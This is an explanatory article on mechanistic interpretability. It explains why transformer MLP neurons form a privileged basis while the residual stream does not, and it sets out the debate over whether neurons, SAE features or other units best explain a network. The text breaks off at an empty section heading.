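# Privileged bases and MLP neurons as units of explanation

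## Neurons, directions and what a privileged basis is

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes inside a neural network that the network's architecture or training treats differently from other directions. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out, step by step, how trained networks compute their outputs. It is important for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, because one part of a transformer has such axes by design, while another part in theory does not. Researchers call the privileged axes in the first part neurons. They still disagree about whether being privileged makes neurons the right units for explaining a network, partly because "privileged" can mean several things.

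### One token through one block

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, but a block's output can reach later blocks only through it. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

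A block has two parts. The attention part copies information into a token's vector from the vectors of other tokens. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector alone:

1. The MLP takes the token's residual stream vector, x, after a normalising step that rescales it.
2. It multiplies x by a matrix U, the up-projection. The result is a longer vector, typically with four times as many entries as the stream.
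3. It applies a nonlinear function f to each entry separately. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting vector, h = f(Ux), holds the MLP activations, and each of its entries is one neuron.
4. It multiplies h by a second matrix D, the down-projection, which brings the vector back to the length of the stream. This vector, m = Dh, is the MLP output.
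5. It adds m to the residual stream.

Some newer models, including the Llama 3 family, also multiply each entry in step 3 by the matching entry from a second up-projection, which still leaves one number per neuron.

Each neuron therefore responds to one pattern in the stream (its row of U). Its activation is a single number that measures how strongly that pattern is present, and the neuron adds a fixed vector (its column of D) to the stream in proportion to that number. Each coordinate of the MLP output, by contrast, combines contributions from all the neurons in the layer, and no nonlinear function acts on it individually. Neuron activations and output coordinates are easy to confuse. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned alternatives used the MLP output when they should have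 used the MLP activations.

The word "neuron" has a broad and a narrow meaning. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any single coordinate of any activation vector, including the residual stream. The dispute over units of explanation concerns the narrow meaning, one coordinate of the MLP activations.

### Axes, directions and rotations

If a layer had only two entries, each of its activation vectors would be a point on graph paper, and the basis would be the two axes. A direction is any arrow from the origin, whether or not it runs along an axis. The amount of a vector that lies along a direction is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. For example, the amount of (3, 4) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

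If we rotate the axes until the first one lies along that arrow, the same point has the coordinates (5, 0). Rotating the axes under a whole cloud of points changes the points' coordinates but not the distances between them. For this reason, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses rotations as a test. If a measurement gets worse after a rotation, the particular axes must have mattered, because the geometry is unchanged.

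If the next step multiplies the vector by a matrix, an engineer can cancel such a rotation by folding its inverse into that matrix, and the network computes exactly what it did before. This is generally not possible when the next step is a function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU.

### Features, and neurons that mix them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word both for the property and for the internal component that carries it. Even the first sense has no agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes mixtures such as "cat plus car". The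 second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes, say, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model finds before any chemist does. They prefer the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They acknowledge that this is slightly circular. It is also odd to define features by reference to neurons in a paper that is mainly about why features often do not correspond to individual neurons.

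Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated features. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives like "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Newer models also have polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) broke down what activates one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the pieces fell into several well-separated clusters of meaning.

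How many neurons count as polysemantic depends on how finely we divide categories. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if the category is species. A unit that responds to dog noses and metal poles is polysemantic under any choice of categories.

Superposition is one hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles to one another. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list two other possible causes: features may be at right angles to one another but not line up with individual neurons, or noise during training may spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. Observing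 a polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that a network uses superposition.

Researchers in this debate often use two tools, sparse autoencoders and ablation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the SAEs that Arora and colleagues use, the set contains eight times as many directions as the activations have dimensions. Researchers hope that each learned direction will represent one feature where a neuron represents several. Ablation means overwriting part of a network, usually with zero or with its average value over many inputs, and observing the effect on the output.

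### What "privileged" means

Elhage and colleagues (2021) say that a basis is privileged when some aspect of the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like the ReLU, encourages features to align with the basis dimensions. They classify the MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream and MLP output as lacking one. They therefore think it makes little sense to look at single coordinates of the residual stream.

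"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) explains a privileged basis with a thought experiment. Suppose a set of activations is multiplied by a random invertible matrix and the weights that follow are multiplied by the inverse. If the result is an identical model with completely different axes, the original basis was not privileged. An activation function breaks that symmetry. Elhage and colleagues warn, however, that "having a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned". They consider a privileged basis the minimum condition for it to make sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable, and a neuron that meets this condition may still not be interpretable.

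These definitions combine a fact about the architecture with an expectation about what training will do with it. Either can hold without the other, so it helps to name them separately, along with a third sense of the term that concerns measurement.

A basis is privileged by architecture if the network's function changes when someone rotates the axes and adjusts only the neighbouring weights to compensate. One can check this from the network's equations without looking at any activations.

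A basis is statistically privileged if activations measured along its axes have a different distribution from activations measured along random directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, test this with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. A higher value means that some axes are special. A value of 3 is weaker evidence that none are, since the features' own activations might be Gaussian. They found values far above 3 in the residual stream, even though nothing in the architecture privileges a basis there.

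A basis is privileged in content if its axes match interpretable properties better than random directions do, or recur more consistently across separately trained networks. de Varda and colleagues distinguish these two conditions because an axis could recur in every network without representing anything a person could name.

An invented example shows how the senses differ. A layer has two neurons, A and B, each with a ReLU, and the network has learned two features: whether a text is in French and whether it is about cooking.

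| Text | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| French | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooking | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| French and cooking | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Other inputs, such as computer code, push one neuron or the other below zero, where the ReLU cuts it off. The architecture therefore makes the neuron basis privileged, but the individual neurons don't correspond to the features. Neuron A is 3 for both French news and an English recipe, and neuron B has the same value for a plain English text and a French recipe. Their sum is 6 exactly when the text is French, and their difference is 2 exactly when it is about cooking, so the features lie along the diagonals rather than the axes. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions.

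Suppose the layer had no ReLUs, so that only matrices acted on it, and training had put French on one axis and cooking on the other. The basis would then be privileged in content but not by architecture. Something else, perhaps the optimizer, would have to explain why the concepts lined up with the axes.

### What a unit of explanation has to do

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as a smaller part of a network that can have an independent meaning. Neurons, directions and SAE features all qualify. But a unit must meet further requirements to be useful in an explanation, and having a special place in the architecture doesn't guarantee that it meets any of them.

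A person has to be able to describe a unit of explanation. If a neuron is active on capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, a label covering all of these is just a list, and it gives little idea of what the neuron will do on the next input.

Intervening on the unit should also have a definite effect. Mueller and colleagues build their survey around this requirement. They treat the parts of a network as mediators, which are intermediate causes between input and output. To measure a mediator's indirect effect, a researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with the mediator forced to another value, and compares the outputs. After "The parents", for example, one could check how far the model's preference for "are" over "is" drops when a given neuron is set to its average. This rules out units that merely correlate with a property the network never uses. The requirement also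 favours neurons for practical reasons. A layer has a finite number of neurons, and a researcher can intervene on them one at a time. There are infinitely many directions, and finding the good ones takes extra learned parameters, which introduce their own errors.

The last demand concerns the level of detail. A whole layer is usually too coarse because it carries many features at once. Ablating it may show where something happens but not how, and tends to disturb things the researcher isn't studying. A single neuron may be too fine if the effect appears only when fifty neurons change together. Black and colleagues ask for a unit that discards unnecessary detail while keeping what is important, which is close to what philosophers of causation call proportionality. A unit can do well on one of these demands and badly on another. Neurons, for example, are very easy to intervene on but have done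 worse on description.

### Three views

The first view is that neurons are the natural units because the architecture privileges them, or at least that they are much better units than their reputation suggests. Arora and colleagues are its leading defenders, and de Varda and colleagues also cite a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, titled *Neural networks are already clean*. The second view is that features are directions that need not line up with neurons, so researchers have to find them, usually with SAEs. Elhage and colleagues gave the best-known statement of this view in the 2022 paper. Black and colleagues have doubts about both neurons and directions, and propose polytopes, which are regions of activation space within which the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. The third view is that there is no one right unit. Williams and colleagues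 would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, and Mueller and colleagues tie the choice of mediator to the goals of the study.

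## The case that the nonlinearity makes neurons the natural units

The case for neurons starts from the fact that adjusting the weights can cancel a rotation of the residual stream but not a rotation of the MLP activations. Both facts follow from the equations, so they are about as secure as anything in interpretability. A claim about explanation requires further premises, one of which doesn't follow from the equations.

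### Rotating the residual stream

Let r be the residual stream vector for one token, and let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Its transpose Rᵀ reverses it, so RᵀR is the identity. If we leave out the normalising step for now, the MLP computes m = D f(Ur) and adds m to r. Now change the weights as follows:

1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, by R. The stream then starts out as Rr instead of r.
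2. Replace every matrix that takes its input from the stream, such as U, with URᵀ. It computes URᵀRr = Ur, so each neuron receives the same number as before.
3. Replace every matrix that adds its output to the stream, such as D, with RD. The MLP output becomes Rm, and the new stream is Rr + Rm = R(r + m), which is the old stream rotated.
4. Multiply the final matrix, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next token, by Rᵀ. This undoes the rotation.

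Attention blocks can be treated the same way, because they also take their input from the stream and add their output to it through matrices. Every coordinate of the stream then has a different value, but the predictions don't change. Elhage and colleagues (2021) argued from this linearity that the stream has no privileged basis, though they left the normalising step out of their argument.

Many transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain and adds an offset. Mean subtraction doesn't commute with rotations. It turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), but if we first rotate (1, 1) by 45 degrees onto the horizontal axis, we get (1.41, 0), and subtracting the mean leaves (0.71, −0.71). As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, mean subtraction singles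 out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. That direction isn't a coordinate axis, so mean subtraction gives no coordinate a special role. The gains do single out the coordinate axes, because they stretch the vector by a separate learned amount along each axis.

An engineer can remove both obstacles. Multiplying each coordinate by a gain is the same as multiplying the vector by a diagonal matrix, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) shows how to absorb that matrix into the next weight matrix. Subtracting the mean is also multiplication by a matrix. If we multiply that matrix into the embedding and into every matrix that adds to the stream, the stream always has a mean of zero and we can drop the subtraction. The remaining step divides the vector by a number proportional to its length, and rotations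 preserve length.

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer converted in this way computes the same function after any rotation of its stream. They used this result to rotate the streams of trained models so that the least important directions fell on particular coordinates, which they then deleted. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while preserving 99% of its performance on a set of tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to run models with 4-bit numbers.

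No conversion is necessary with a simpler normalising step, RMSNorm with one shared gain α. It computes αr / RMS(r), where RMS(r) is the square root of the average squared coordinate. A rotation R leaves this quantity unchanged, so normalising a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating a normalised one. Elhage and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with this step and found that it performed as well as one with LayerNorm. They then multiplied a random rotation into all its matrices. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. The invariance therefore holds despite the rounding errors of real hardware.

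The same paper states the principle for any full-rank linear transformation of the stream, which is too broad for a network that normalises. Stretching one direction changes the vector's length, which changes the number that RMSNorm divides by. For RMSNorm without gains, Li and Shen give the narrower family that works, which consists of rotations and reflections together with one positive scale factor for the whole stream. These transformations still make the individual coordinates arbitrary as far as the architecture is concerned, although trained models have outlier dimensions that one would not expect from this symmetry.

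### Why the same procedure fails inside the MLP

Rotating the MLP activations generally changes what the MLP computes. Let z = Ux be the input to the nonlinear function f. Replacing U with RU, where R is a rotation, turns z into Rz. We could try to compensate by replacing D with DRᵀ, so that the MLP computes DRᵀf(Rz) instead of Df(z). These are equal for every D only if f(Rz) = Rf(z), which is generally false when f is nonlinear and acts on each coordinate separately.

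Applying a ReLU to z = (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating z counterclockwise by 45 degrees first turns it into about (1.41, 0). Neither entry is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

Replacing Rᵀ with another matrix wouldn't help. The same rotation turns z = (−3, 1) into two negative numbers, and the ReLU sets both to zero. The plain layer gives (0, 1) for this input, and no matrix can turn (0, 0) into (0, 1).

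Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tested whether retraining could make up for such a change. They took a small image classifier, transformed the input to one of its ReLU layers, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for 50 more passes through the data. The network lost significantly more accuracy after a random rotation than after a random reordering and positive rescaling of the layer's channels, which correspond to neurons in an image network.

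### The changes of basis that survive

Reordering and positive rescaling do less damage because, in a ReLU layer, a change to D can cancel them exactly. Godfrey and colleagues ask for which invertible matrices A there is a matrix B such that f(Az) = Bf(z) for every z. Every invertible A qualifies if f is the identity, but if f is the ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For example, doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, so halving its column of D cancels the change. Only reorderings qualify for the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, because doubling its input doesn't exactly double its output.

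No elementwise nonlinear function allows neurons to mix. Suppose a new neuron combined two old ones and had the value f(az₁ + bz₂), with a and b both nonzero. For a matrix B to map the old activations to the new ones, this value would have to be a weighted sum of the old activations, including some multiple p of f(z₁). Taking the derivative with respect to z₁ gives a·f′(az₁ + bz₂) = p·f′(z₁). If we vary z₂ while holding z₁ fixed, the left side changes, because the slope of a nonlinear function isn't constant, but the right side doesn't. So a and b can't both be nonzero.

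Conversely, Godfrey and colleagues also prove that knowing which changes of basis a ReLU layer permits is enough to work out where its neuron axes are. These changes only exchange the axes among themselves, but they move any other direction to infinitely many directions. This part of the symmetry argument comes closest to justifying a focus on neurons, though Godfrey and colleagues say only that it could "potentially" do so.

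One can also split a ReLU neuron into several weaker copies whose activations add up to the original, as Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. The function the layer computes therefore doesn't fix the number of neurons. But each copy still responds to the original neuron's pattern, so splitting doesn't mix neurons either.

### Gated MLPs

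Most of this theory grew up around the ReLU and its relatives, but the Llama models and many others use gated MLPs. In the usual version, SwiGLU, each neuron has two input vectors. One feeds the gate, which passes through a smooth nonlinear function called Swish. The other feeds the "up" factor, which passes through no function. The neuron's activation is the product of the two:

h = Swish(gate · x) × (up · x)

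These neurons still can't be mixed. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) derives that the neurons of a SwiGLU layer have a permutation symmetry but no full rotation symmetry, and that other gated designs have the same permutation symmetry. Unlike with a ReLU neuron, we can multiply a neuron's up vector by any nonzero number c, including a negative one, and divide its column of D by c without changing the layer's output. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that the gate vector can't be rescaled this way, because multiplying the input to Swish by c doesn't multiply its output by c.

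Suppose a neuron's gate is 0.9 and its up factor is 2, so its activation is 1.8. If its column of D is (1, 0), it adds (1.8, 0) to the stream. If we multiply the up vector by −2 and divide the column by −2, the activation becomes −3.6 and the column becomes (−0.5, 0), but the neuron still adds (1.8, 0).

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the texts on which it activates most strongly. With a gated neuron, flipping the sign swaps the texts that produce the most positive activations with those that produce the most negative ones, so two researchers with functionally identical copies of a model could label the same neuron differently. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, emphasise that a gated neuron can have strong activations of either sign, so it adds its output vector to the residual stream in some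 contexts and subtracts it in others. A label should therefore cover both signs and describe what the neuron adds in each case.

Scale causes a similar problem. An activation of 10 in one neuron and 2 in another doesn't show that the first matters more, because the neurons' output vectors may differ in length. Weight gradients also depend on scale. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying the up weights by c and dividing the down weights by c leaves the function unchanged, but divides the gradient of the up weights by c and multiplies the gradient of the down weights by c. The score that Arora and colleagues use to rank neurons doesn't depend on c, because it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient with respect to that activation, and the two factors of c cancel.

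Training may determine some features of the weights that the function alone does not. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces the scaling symmetry. For a gated neuron, weight decay favours a balance between the sizes of the up and output vectors, but it does not fix the sign, because a vector and its negative have the same length.

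### Bilinear MLPs

A bilinear MLP drops the nonlinear function, so its activations are h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ means that matching entries are multiplied. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) proposed studying these layers because they are much easier to analyse than standard ones. In tests on language models of about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers did at least as well per parameter as ReLU and GELU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

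The neuron axes keep their special status here even though no activation function acts on them, because the layer multiplies Wx and Vx entry by entry. If Wx = (1, 0) and Vx = (0, 1), the activations are (0, 0). If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, multiply their matching entries and rotate the result back, we get (0, 0.71) instead. Sharkey writes that linear transformations imply no privileged basis, which is true of W and V separately, but the entrywise product of Wx and Vx supplies one.

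The table summarises the freedoms in each case, leaving aside the splitting of neurons.

| Part of the transformer | Changes that leave the function intact |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with one shared gain | Any rotation or reflection, and one overall positive scale |
| ReLU MLP | Order of the neurons; positive scale of each |
| GELU MLP | Order of the neurons |
| SwiGLU MLP | Order of the neurons; scale and sign of each up factor |
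| Bilinear MLP | Order of the neurons; scale and sign of both factors |

The bilinear case is also awkward for defenders of neurons in another way. Consider a neuron that computes x₁x₂. This equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so two squared terms, one along each diagonal, describe the computation just as exactly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. For any chosen output direction, they collect the coefficients of the layer's pairwise input products into a symmetric matrix and compute its eigenvectors. The output along that direction is then exactly a weighted sum of squares, one per eigenvector.

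In small networks that classify handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes of particular digits and recurred across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions). But Pearce and colleagues need meaningful output directions to start from, which they took from SAEs in deeper language models, and they can't guarantee that each eigenvector has a single meaning. Their method does show that a layer can have axes privileged by architecture and still allow an exact description in other terms. The case for neurons is stronger in standard MLPs. Sharkey sees no comparable way to take them apart, because one has to run the input through the activation function to find out which entries it lets through.

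### From broken symmetry to units of explanation

No one paper sets out the whole argument from these facts to the conclusion that researchers should explain networks in terms of neurons. Godfrey and colleagues supply the symmetry results, and Arora and colleagues the practical advantages. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. A good unit of explanation shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes that makes no difference to what the network computes.
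2. The coordinates of the residual stream do depend on such a choice, because one can rotate them and cancel the rotation in the weights.
3. Neurons don't. The changes of basis that an MLP's nonlinearity permits may reorder or rescale its neurons, but never mix them.
4. Neurons are where an MLP makes its nonlinear decisions. The matrices before and after them only form weighted sums. Without the nonlinear function, U and D would collapse into the single matrix DU, and there would be no neurons to discuss.
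5. Neurons come with the model and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers don't have to train anything to find them, and the full set of activations determines the MLP output exactly.
6. Features have an incentive to align with the neuron axes, and in trained networks they do align, at least well enough for people to describe single neurons or small groups of them.
7. Therefore neurons are the natural units for explaining what an MLP does.

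Premises 2 and 3 are mathematics. Premise 1 is hard to reject outright, but it only counts against some candidate units, such as the coordinates of the residual stream. It doesn't show that the remaining candidates are good units. A direction in the residual stream also satisfies the premise if a researcher identifies it by what it does rather than by its coordinates, since it rotates along with everything else.

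Premise 4 makes neurons more than a convenient list of numbers. A complete explanation of why an MLP responded to one input and not to a similar one has to mention which neurons became active, because nothing else in the MLP could have treated the two inputs in qualitatively different ways. The premise covers only MLPs, however, which according to Sharkey hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Attention also has a nonlinear step, but it acts on scores that compare one token with another. Li and Shen note that one can transform the query vectors in an attention head by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys without changing those scores, although some ways of encoding word order restrict this. So the argument does not identify neurons in attention.

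Premise 5 matters in practice because whatever an SAE fails to reproduce ends up in an error term that has no interpretation. Arora and colleagues add that learned features can themselves be polysemantic, and that using them to follow a model through training takes extra computation. But any rotated basis also avoids reconstruction error, since we can recover the original activations exactly by rotating back. Unlike an arbitrary rotated basis, neurons also have the properties described in premises 3 and 4.

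The symmetry argument doesn't establish premise 6. A transformer with random weights has the same symmetries as a trained one. Its nonlinear decisions also happen at its neurons, which come with the model and leave no reconstruction error. Premises 1 to 5 all hold for it, yet nobody would expect one of its neurons to stand for French. Whether a trained neuron does depends on what training produced, so it has to be measured.

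Training might favour giving each feature its own neuron, because the ReLU can then set a weak or noisy signal to zero without affecting any other feature. If the features for French and cooking are both spread across neurons A and B, each ReLU acts on a mixture of the two, and the point at which it cuts off the French signal depends on how much cooking is in the text. But this incentive can lose out to a stronger one, and Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue that superposition pushes features away from the axes.

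Arora and colleagues adopt the 2021 definition of a privileged basis, which hides this gap because calling neurons privileged in that sense already assumes the incentive in premise 6. They are more careful in their own argument, where they offer the privileged basis as a hypothesis about why circuits built from MLP activations were smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. Their case for neurons depends on how well those circuits perform.

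Comparisons of separately trained networks suggest that alignment is partial. Theus and colleagues matched up pairs of independently trained GPT-2 models by rotating the residual stream and reordering each layer's neurons. They could then blend the two models' weights with little or no rise in loss, so much of the difference between the models lay in choices that don't affect what they compute. But allowing a neuron in one model to match a combination of several in the other improved the results further.

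Godfrey and colleagues found a similar gap when they joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. A connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale channels lowered accuracy by less than 10% at all but one of the layers they tried. A connecting layer that could also mix channels barely lowered it. If both networks had represented the same features, each in its own channel, mixing would not have improved accuracy.

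## The case that features need not line up with neurons

Researchers who hold the second view accept the symmetry argument and agree that the nonlinearity makes features more likely to line up with neurons. But in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition can outweigh this effect, because a layer can represent more features when they share neurons.

### Why sharing neurons can pay

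Here is an invented example. A layer has two ReLU neurons and three features to represent: whether a text is about chess, whether it is in Hebrew and whether it mentions volcanoes. Each feature is either 0 or 1. The first neuron, h₁, adds up chess and volcanoes, and the second, h₂, adds up Hebrew and volcanoes. The next layer recovers the features with three ReLUs of its own:

- chess = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
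- Hebrew = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)
- volcanoes = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

| Text | h₁ | h₂ | Chess | Hebrew | Volcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hebrew | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Volcanoes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess, in Hebrew | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, yet the next layer recovers every feature as long as only one is present. The code fails when features occur together. For example, a Hebrew text about chess produces the same activations as an English text about volcanoes.

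Whether that matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature independently appears in one text in a hundred, two or more coincide in about 3 texts out of 10,000. Giving chess and Hebrew a neuron each and dropping volcanoes instead would fail in 100 texts out of 10,000. If each feature appears in half of all texts, the two arrangements fail equally often. Sharing neurons therefore works better when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Many features of language are extremely sparse, since hardly any tokens refer to a given person or town.

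The example also depends on the ReLUs in the next layer. Without them, a chess text would give Hebrew a value of −1. Elhage and colleagues use the loss function to show that when only one feature is active, negative interference adds nothing to the loss if there is a ReLU at the output, and a negative bias (the −1 in the volcano formula) can cancel small positive interference too. They also find that in a purely linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss. So the kind of function that privileges the neuron axes also makes it practical for a network to use features that don't line up with them.

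### Training a small network to compute absolute values

Elhage and colleagues first trained a network with ten features and five ReLU neurons to reproduce its input. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic, meaning it represented one feature. When they were present at most 4% of the time, each feature was represented by a different pair of neurons (five neurons make exactly ten pairs). But copying an input doesn't require a nonlinearity, and the network bypassed the ReLU where possible, for example by keeping all its neurons in the positive range, where a ReLU leaves values unchanged.

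They therefore switched to a task that needs it, computing the absolute value of every feature. Two ReLU neurons can do this exactly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The network computed h = ReLU(W₁x) and then y = ReLU(W₂h + b), and was trained to minimise squared error weighted by each feature's importance. With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution, using one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side.

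The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to represent 20 features without any sharing a neuron. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the first 20 carried about 99% of the total importance. The researchers varied only how often features were present and judged by eye how much the neurons mixed features.

| How often each feature is present | What the neurons look like |
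|---|---|
| 100% or 30% | All monosemantic |
| 10% | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | A few highly polysemantic, serving unimportant features |
| 1% | More of them polysemantic |
| 0.3% | The polysemantic ones more mixed still |
| 0.1% | All highly polysemantic |

The architecture, and therefore the privileged basis, is the same in every row, so it is differences in the statistics of the data that explain why one network has clean neurons and another has none.

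In one of the less crowded networks, Elhage and colleagues worked out how two features shared a neuron. Suppose the neuron computes h = ReLU(2p − q/2) and adds h/2 to the output for p and 2h to the output for q. If q is −1 and p is 0, h is 0.5. The output for q gets the correct value of 1, and the output for p is off by only 0.25. If p is 1 and q is 0, h is 2. The output for p again gets the correct value of 1, but the output for q gets 4 instead of 0. Whenever p is positive, a second neuron inhibits the output for q strongly enough to push it below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to 0. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would conclude that the network confuses p with q, but the network computes both fairly well.

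Many neurons in these intermediate networks had one large weight for a main feature and smaller weights for others. Their strongest activations would look monosemantic, while their weaker ones would reflect a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models show the same pattern. This complicates any study that labels neurons from the texts that activate them most.

The experiment proves that training can produce superposition in a layer with a privileged basis, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition. The artificial features were independent and had nothing in common, so any two that shared a neuron were paired arbitrarily. In a real network, two features might also share a neuron because they are related.

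### Strengthening the incentive to align

If the usual incentive to align with neurons is too weak, one can try to strengthen it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function of a transformer's MLPs with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values taking most of the total. Multiplying each value by its share weakens features spread across several neurons much more than features concentrated in one. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

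Some of the researchers then rated neurons from SoLU models and from otherwise identical ordinary models, without knowing which were which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 text snippets, and called the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They rated 60 neurons per model, so the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

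The architecture privileges neurons in both kinds of model, so the rise from 35% to 60% shows that alignment is a matter of degree and that design choices affect it. But with SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm step after the activation function, but they came to suspect that this step brought superposition back. LayerNorm divides a vector by the spread of its values, so a vector that SoLU had shrunk regains its size. Features spread over many neurons could pass through SoLU as small activations, which few people would examine, and then have their full effect on the rest of the model.

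To check the suspicion that SoLU makes some features easier to see and others harder to see, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated texts were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher wasn't blinded, but the result is consistent with the suspicion.

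Elhage and colleagues call the recovery "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for superposition over other explanations of polysemanticity. The evidence is circumstantial because some of the recovery may have come from LayerNorm fixing the scale of the activations and making training easier, which is why they originally added it. In a later note on the paper, they became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. They had found that a neuron's strongest activations were a poor guide to whether it was monosemantic overall, at least in models designed to make those activations look clean.

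### Neurons against learned features in 2023

Anthropic's researchers next left the network unchanged and trained an SAE to find its features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and reported the result that did most to turn the field away from neurons. A rater scored neurons and SAE features on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median SAE feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that a score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

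An OpenAI project from the same year, which used GPT-4 to write short explanations of neurons in GPT-2, provided similar evidence. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%).

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The first concerned a tiny model, and the second depended on how well a 2023 language model could guess a rule from examples. Both measured whether someone could describe a unit, not whether the unit is useful for tracing a computation. Neurons have since done much better against SAE features when used for tracing.

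### Regions of activation space

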